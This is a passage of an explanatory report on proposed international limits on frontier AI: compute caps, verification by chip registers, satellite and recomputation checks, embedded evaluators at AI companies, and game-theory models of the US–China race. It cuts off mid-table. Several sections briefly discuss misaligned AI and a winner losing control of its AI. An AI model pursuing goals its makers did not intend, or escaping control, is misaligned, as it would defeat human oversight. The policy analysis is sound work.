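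Legal scholars have also written about the subject. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and release models.

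The compute caps, the halt, the inspectorate and the lists of red lines remain proposals, and no government is known to have submitted any of them as treaty text in an international forum.

The closest governments have come to international rules for frontier AI is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to Stubb's office in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Four days later it had the support of 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Its supporters want mandatory safety tests and independent audits for advanced models, and the initiative has revived discussion of an international supervisory body. The United States and China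 did not join. The call is a political appeal and creates no legal obligations.

### Where the main governments stand

The United States opposes global limits on AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. His government agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with China the same week, so it appears to object more to multilateral rules than to agreements with a rival.

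China speaks much more favourably about international governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. Supporting such a body requires little of China, because the proposal set no limit on what Chinese companies may train. China also refused to sign in Seoul, which is another reason not to take its general support for governance as support for a particular limit.

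The EU has gone furthest in making law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including American companies that sell in Europe. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not limit the size of the models they train. Several EU members, including Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, were among the first to join the September call. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that countries needed to be able to audit AI models themselves, and that France intended to take part in the race to build them.

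Britain started the summits and founded the first government institute for testing frontier models, but it has moved closer to the American position since it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. India signed the Bletchley Declaration, co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the one in New Delhi. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for common global standards that would also give poorer countries access to AI. At home, India relies mostly on existing laws and voluntary guidelines. Neither country has proposed a binding cap on frontier models.

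### What the companies have said

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is stricter than anything governments have accepted, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it.

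Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a joint international research centre and an inspectorate like the IAEA. Companies disagree about whether to slow development for safety, according to Perspektif.

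Six days after the Security Council briefing, Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the pledge recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority would receive reports or punish violations. Görgen is a critic of the industry, but if his description is right, the pledge contains none of the outside checks that an international agreement would need.

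## Could a limit on frontier AI be verified?

A cap on training compute is the easiest of the proposed limits on frontier AI to check, because computing on that scale takes chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can count or photograph. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. A ban on dangerous research would be much harder to check, since some of that research needs only a few people and a modest number of chips.

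*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Developers would declare their large training runs, and inspectors would check that each declaration was true. Inspectors would also have to establish that nobody was training anything undeclared, either on chips the inspectors knew about or in a hidden data centre. The table compares four kinds of evidence they could use.

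| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | What it discloses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How much computing power a country could have | What the chips do; smuggled and resold chips | Companies' orders and a country's total capacity | Sellers keep records, but no international register exists |
| Data centres seen from outside | Location, construction and rough capacity | Small sites; what a site is computing | Little that satellites do not already show | Researchers do this now |
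| Records of training runs | How much computing a declared run used | Chips outside the system; records faked on insecure equipment | Models, code and data, unless the equipment protects them | Mostly research |
| Staff and inspectors | Plans, secret projects and whether the records make sense | What a few loyal people keep to themselves | Potentially anything the staff know | Voluntary schemes at two American companies |

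### How large is a forbidden training run?

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP makes a convenient example. The number of chips a run needs is

N = C / (r × t),

where C is the training compute, r is the number of operations each chip delivers per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and the run lasts 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), N is about 9,600. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the cluster draws about 13.5 megawatts.

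The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of an Nvidia H100's peak, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. The power figure includes each chip's share of the server around it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* implies a similar figure, 1.5 kilowatts a chip, for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 112,000 chips and 170 megawatts of power. Huawei's chips are slower than H100s, so the same run would take about 20 megawatts there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. On that estimate, the newer chips at Colossus 2 could do the run with about 8 megawatts.

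Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in September 2026, with 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. By November Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The example run would occupy little more than 1 per cent of New Carlisle. Using the whole site, it could in principle finish in less than half a day.

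Better training methods reduce the number of chips and the power needed. If methods become three times more efficient each year, the same result after two years needs a ninth of the computing, or about 1,070 chips and 1.5 megawatts. The table repeats the calculation for training runs of other sizes.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips for 30 days | Power | Chips for the same result two years later | Power two years later |
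|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 960 | 1.4 MW | 110 | 0.15 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 13.5 MW | 1,070 | 1.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 MW | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 965,000 | 1,350 MW | 107,000 | 150 MW |

Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. Outside researchers would have a fair chance of noticing a site built for a month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could easily miss one built for 10²⁵. A violator could also avoid notice by using a tenth of the chips for ten months, or by spreading the chips over several buildings. The lower ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce by looking for buildings, so the draft depends heavily on its rule that owners declare even small clusters.

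Efficiency gains also weaken a cap even if everyone obeys it, which is why MIRI set its ceiling so low. After two years of threefold annual gains, a legal run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would have to monitor smaller clusters.

### How fast are training methods improving?

The threefold rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, a combined gain of about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the example run would still need about 2,700 chips after two years.

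Patel and Han's largest experiments used a millionth of the compute in the example, and many new methods help more as runs get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one design saves 10 per cent on a small run but makes a very large one four times more efficient. Small experiments may therefore underestimate progress at the frontier. The same fact could help a treaty, because some improvements might never appear if nobody could train larger models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that progress in methods might then be much slower, though it also cites evidence against this.

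More recent evidence comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training makes it useful. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

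Better methods or larger training runs could explain the change. A LessWrong forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but unlikely. Nobody can yet say how long a particular compute cap would hold capabilities down, so a treaty would need a way to revise the cap quickly.

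### Counting chips and watching buildings

Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them there more easily than search a country for them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because hidden data centres would be difficult to detect. A register could record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could check a random sample.

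The register would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million registered chips and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for the example run.

Chips sold before the register began would leave a larger gap. Governments would have to trace them through sales records and owners' declarations, and some have already reached China in breach of American export controls. The gap grows with delay because companies keep installing more chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Old chips eventually wear out or become uneconomic to run, but a government training a forbidden model might be willing to pay for the extra electricity.

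A register would reveal the amount and location of a country's computing power to its rivals. Baker thinks governments could accept this, since nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even disclosed those of nuclear weapon bases.

Large data centres are hard to conceal. By August 2026 Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Epoch AI's researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company statements, and sometimes use drones or thermal images. When they do not know which chips a site contains, they may estimate its power from the cooling equipment. They say their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

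That is accurate enough to tell whether a country is building another Colossus, but not to check a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI reduced its estimate for Horinger from the equivalent of 89,000 H100s to 81,000. This correction, to a site researchers already knew about, was almost as large as the whole cluster in the example. Power and heat also show only that the chips are busy, not whether they are working on one job or many.

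### Checking what the chips did

To find out whether a known site is training a forbidden model, inspectors need records from inside it. One method works by repeating small parts of the calculation:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the code and data it used since the last copy. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, so that it cannot swap the files later.
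2. Inspectors pick some of the intervals between copies at random, and a computer they trust repeats the work.
3. If the results match, the chips probably did the declared work in those intervals.
4. Inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the site's chips could have done, judging by their power use or data traffic. A gap may mean hidden training.

If a developer faked 5 per cent of the intervals, repeating 60 intervals chosen at random would expose at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time.

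The difficulty is making each step secure against a government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that someone might write code and data designed to pass the repeat test while concealing something else. Inspectors also need to know how much work a cluster should have done for the power it drew, or a violator could hide a forbidden run in the margin of error.

Security features inside the chips could give the most complete records, but the inspecting country would have to trust the chipmaker, and owners might have to replace older chips. Power meters, or devices that intercept data between chips, could be attached to existing equipment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

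*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. Devices would record the traffic between chips. The inspected and inspecting countries would each supply a computer they trusted to repeat the work, and would then compare the results confidentially. Neither government would need to trust the other's computer, but the system is still a proposal.

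Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a model from running one, since the same chips do both. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a much smaller group can answer a user's question. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore allows limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication between chips, which would make these limits less effective.

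### What a compute cap leaves out

A model can also become more capable without further training. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more computing power on a question, so a company could stay under a training cap and still get better answers from its existing model by running it on far more chips. Governments could limit this computing too, but then inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary service to millions of customers.

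Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, run them or train them further, and no inspector could find all the copies. A cap on training compute could still restrict the next generation of models if it counted the compute used on the original model towards the total for any model built from it. Without that rule, a developer could take an open model trained just below the cap and keep training it past the cap.

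In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure of the result of training, to be used alongside measures of computing. Developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would not become looser as pretraining methods improved.

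But pretraining loss ignores *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026) raised this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published comparable figures for Anthropic on 4 December. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more capability from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that loss figures depend on the test data and on how each model divides up text, so they are hard to compare between companies.

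Pachocki acknowledges that publishing even this single number gives competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that disadvantage.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one could cancel out limits on another. A new algorithm gives off no heat that a satellite could detect, so inspectors would probably have to talk to the people who invented it or read their files.

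### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready sooner than special hardware, because they require no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Two American companies have recently begun a related experiment by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

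In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In October the company announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential information.

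METR's first major assessment under these terms looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including figures on training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

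METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR also publicly disagreed with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

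OpenAI has allowed less access. Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

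OpenAI's terms for outside assessors differ between organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may redact non-public information. Transluce may say what it asked for and did not get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

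Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. This restriction would be a serious flaw in a treaty. A company that broke a training cap would do so before releasing the model, so an inspector has to be able to report on unreleased models.

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The last objection matters most for an international agreement. Baker and colleagues note that under a treaty, governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but neither company has accepted a condition like that.

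The redactions weaken the case for inspection less than they may seem to, because an inspector can report a violation without publishing the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, yet the company let METR, an American nonprofit, see such data while keeping it from competitors. An international inspectorate would probably include Chinese staff, and nobody has tested whether an American laboratory would show them the same data, or whether a Chinese laboratory would admit American inspectors.

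The September White House pledge may support outside checks slightly more than Görgen's account suggested. Anthropic writes that the signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But companies still negotiate outside access themselves, and the pledge does not apply to laboratories in other countries.

### Optimists and sceptics

Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying rules on large clusters of AI chips would be no worse than those already managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need inspection methods that protect secrets, and an early, incomplete system that they could expand when they had the political will. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* also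 finds workable approaches, but predicts severe political difficulty in verifying mobile devices such as weapons.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified with verifying a limit, but they expect that cheats could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

In *Proving the Negative*, an August article in the magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology would necessarily make agreement easier. He accepts that a large training run is fairly visible. But he imagines a modest treaty under which the United States and China declare their largest runs in advance without limiting them. Even this treaty would require information about chips, networks and workloads that might show a rival how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power or where the weak points were.

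Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Treaty opponents in the other country cite that doubt and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI can make the loop worse, because the software that helps inspectors spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. Before handing over data, a government would have to consider what a rival might learn from it using future systems.

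His main remedy is monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected state confirm what information left the building. Cankaya's shared computers have a similar purpose. A system that reported only whether a run matched its declaration would give a rival much less to analyse than one that handed over detailed logs. But Daley points out that intelligence agencies could combine even a narrow report with satellite images, hiring records and other information, and no treaty could prevent this. He thinks it is still unproven that such a system would work against a state.

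Both sides think the necessary tools are not ready and recommend building and testing them before governments negotiate. They differ mainly over whether better tools would settle the argument. The nuclear test talks support Daley on this point, since better seismology did not end the objections, but governments that want an agreement still need the tools.

Speed may be the hardest requirement to meet. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The example run takes a month on 9,600 chips and less than a day at the largest sites, so yearly inspections would come far too late. Monitoring would have to continue throughout training, with a response to violations agreed in advance. Experts spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty, and Daley thinks that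 would be too long for AI.

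## Do the old obstacles apply more strongly to frontier AI?

Frontier AI changes faster than any technology that inspectors have had to monitor, but a limit on it would have some advantages that earlier proposals lacked. The table compares how much each of the seven obstacles from the failed talks would hinder a limit on frontier AI, such as a cap on training compute.

| Obstacle | Compared with the older technologies | Main reason |
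|---|---|---|
| Detection | Weaker for large training runs, at least as strong for research | Frontier training needs scarce chips and large sites, but a new algorithm does not. |
| Disclosure | Stronger | The same chips and models serve companies, intelligence agencies and armies. |
| Disputed definitions | Similar | Negotiators can count computing operations but do not agree on what superintelligence is. |
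| Expected advantage | Stronger | Governments expect wealth as well as military power. |
| Unequal capabilities | Similar | A cap would freeze a lead that China wants to close and the United States wants to keep. |
| Consensus rule | Weaker | The two leading countries could begin without a UN forum. |
| Firms or scientists | Stronger, but companies disagree | Private companies build the technology, and some of them have asked for limits. |

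Speed is an eighth obstacle, which mattered less for most of the older technologies.

### What governments expect to win

Interceptors in orbit and drones that resist jamming are useful mainly in a war or a crisis, but governments expect AI both to strengthen their armed forces and to make their economies richer in peacetime. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, argues that these military and economic motives reinforce each other. Pressure to advance AI would remain if either armies stopped competing or companies slowed down.

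Dodge and Hochberg write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. President Trump reasoned similarly in September 2026. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, without giving specifics, but did not want to give up the American edge over China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

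In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) writes that neither country is likely to accept any limit on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He has a financial interest in the question because he invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, but current American policy supports his prediction.

These expectations may be exaggerated. Lamberth and Scharre warn that talk of AI as a "game-changing" weapon could hinder arms control, even where armies are investing less than it suggests. Governments decide whether to accept a limit before they know how useful the technology will be, so exaggerated expectations can block an agreement as effectively as accurate ones.

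### What inspectors would learn

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe expected international limits on AI to fail because of problems with detection and disclosure, and advised governments to regulate behaviour instead. They repeated the argument in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), calling proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. Unlike a nuclear inspector, someone who examined the algorithms and training data of a general-purpose model might learn about everything its owners use it for.

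Their argument is strongest against a rule that permits civilian AI and forbids military AI, because inspectors would have to find out what a model was for. A cap on training compute would apply to every large model, so inspectors would not need to tell civilian models from military ones. But it would sacrifice civilian benefits along with military ones, as a ban on all motor vehicles would. Inspectors would also still visit sites that do commercial and secret work, so the disclosure problem would remain.

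In the same chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose "AI cartels", groups of leading states and companies that would set common standards for putting AI into weapons. Members could, for example, require military AI to run on distinct hardware so that rivals could recognise it. Companies might join to keep access to markets or government resources. The standards could make later limits on weapons easier to check, but they would not restrict the training of more capable models.

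Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but they are more hopeful about narrow limits. They suggest basing these limits on what outsiders can observe. For instance, a treaty could prohibit all small armed drones instead of only those with software for hunting people. States could also agree on how unmanned ships should behave near other vessels.

Rules about the software itself would need continuous monitoring to catch later updates, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that an innocent update just before a conflict might look like a violation. Their proposals could limit some dangerous weapons but would not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

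### Companies with money and influence

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead AI development. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that companies competing to be first may give too little weight to national interests. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

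Drug companies helped weaken the inspections proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies have more at stake, because a training cap would restrict their main product. Ferguson blames the technology industry's political power for weakening American export controls on China. If he is right, companies can already undermine restrictions that the government wants.

But the industry does not uniformly oppose limits. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reports that in September some of the industry's best-known leaders called for more government oversight and Trump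 pushed back. Company lobbying therefore cannot fully explain the American position. A company may want a limit only if it also binds its competitors, which is a reason for a common rule rather than for restraint by one firm.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

The missiles that SALT I limited took years to build and deploy, whereas AI changes within months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert surveyed in spring 2026 expected the longest software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

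Speed could also undermine an agreement that both sides were keeping. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips. If the second country secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to monitor more closely.

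In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. The following changes would alter that result:

- Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last about 32 months.
- Doubling the cost would make the pause unworkable from the beginning.
- Verified safety research by both countries would extend the pause to about 25 months, since each would gain more from keeping it.

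Gan wanted to test a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. None of these versions lasts that long. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs and on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a treaty could last longer if it limited new data centres as well as training runs. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring. If the model also included the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn too much, the pause would probably be shorter.

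### Fewer countries and scarcer equipment

Lamberth and Scharre observe that the Cold War made arms control easier because only two countries had to agree. The leading AI developers are also concentrated in two countries, the United States and China. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, whereas a cyber weapon needs little more than skilled people and ordinary computers. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Perry World House, lists the few companies behind most advanced chips, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

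The two governments could therefore agree on a training limit without waiting for a UN body to reach consensus. They could not enforce it alone, because, as Daley notes, other countries host chips and cloud services that a violator could use. American export controls may also make inspection harder in time, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry, and inspectors would then have to track two separate supply chains.

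Ferguson argues that the components of AI weapons, including open-source models, have already spread too widely for anyone to control. That is true of older models. According to Lamberth and Scharre, developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 within 14 months and of its image generator DALL·E within 15. But only a few organisations can train the next frontier model, so a limit on new training runs would need the cooperation of far fewer governments than a limit on how people use existing models.

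### What would the treaty forbid?

A treaty against "AI" would be far too vague, and researchers have no agreed definition of superintelligence either. A change in official US terminology has made this harder. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the official term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). If "Super Intelligence" now means all AI, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds in Washington like a proposal to ban ordinary chatbots.

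A compute threshold avoids this dispute because it is a number that does not depend on anyone's intentions. No equally simple measure exists for cyber weapons or gain-of-function research. But negotiators could agree on a threshold quickly and then argue every year about how far to lower it as training methods improve.

### Does a shared danger change the incentives?

Many people think the AI race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual argument, which it summarises as "if we don't build it, then they will". If the winner of the race might lose control of its own AI, winning may not be worth the risk.

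Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident the other would too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation can become stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding such risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

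A small model with invented values illustrates the argument. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a country, a mutual limit is worth 0.5, falling behind is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −L to everyone. If a country cheats on the limit while its rival complies, it causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise wins. It expects

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L

from cheating, compared with 0.5 from complying. Cheating therefore stops paying once p is greater than 0.5/(1 + L). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (L = 1), the threshold is 25 per cent. If it is nine times as bad (L = 9), the threshold is 5 per cent.

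Monitoring lowers the thresholds further, to about 17 and 3 per cent if inspectors might catch the cheat in time and it therefore wins only 80 per cent of the races that end without catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar model in which rapid detection reduces a cheat's chance of winning to about half. At those odds, cheating in the illustration would gain nothing even if AI were perfectly safe.

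### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing, however terrible the catastrophe. In the illustration, suppose the rival is already racing and will cause a catastrophe with probability p whatever the other country does. A country that stays out expects −pL. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5(1 − p) − pL. The expected loss from catastrophe, pL, is the same either way, so joining is better whenever p is below 1.

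Tan's conclusion depends on the danger being much the same whether or not a second country joins the race. A second racer could add to the danger, for example because both countries then spend less time on safety tests. If L = 9 and the risk is 10 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two, staying out is worth −0.9 and joining −0.925, so staying out is slightly better.

Tan explains the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues partly by timing. They model a choice made before the race starts, while he assumes it is under way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find room for both outcomes in one model. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a pause to concentrate on safety removes the risk. When the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

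- Two equally capable countries can keep a joint pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- A country would pause while an equal rival kept racing only if a catastrophe were about nine times as bad.
- A country far behind would keep a joint pause only if a catastrophe were about four times as bad, because racing gives it a chance it would otherwise lack.

When the figure is between 1.6 and nine, two equal rivals will each do what they expect the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Better verification could then change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. The higher figure for a country far behind also fits the history of missile talks, which succeeded after the Soviet Union had caught up.

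### Could an AI lead be permanent?

Neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation in a nuclear war, and Daley writes that some arms agreements rested partly on accepting this mutual vulnerability. An AI race might not offer that basis for restraint. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals and keep its lead indefinitely, winning would be worth much more than any advantage in missiles. In the illustration, increasing the value of winning from 1 to 5, with L still at 9, raises the threshold from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent.

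The possibility of a permanent lead also gives the two sides different interests. Daley points out that the country behind would welcome early warning of its rival's progress, while the leader would have little reason to provide it.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a lead would last. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and think uncertainty about any lead would discourage dramatic attempts to exploit it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a country can dominate the world through AI only if it keeps control of that AI. Rapid self-improvement might produce a large lead, but it would also make losing control more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that belief in a decisive lead makes the race more dangerous, since a rival that expects to lose everything may start a war first.

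These replies are reasons to put a lower expected value on winning, but they do not rule out a permanent lead. Nuclear rivals knew in the 1970s that neither could escape retaliation. Governments cannot yet know whether the same will be true of AI, and those that most expect a permanent lead have the least reason to accept a limit.

### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

The shared-danger argument works only if governments believe in the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

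| Catastrophe caused by AI | If AI progresses slowly until 2030 | If AI progresses rapidly until 2030 |
|---|---|---|
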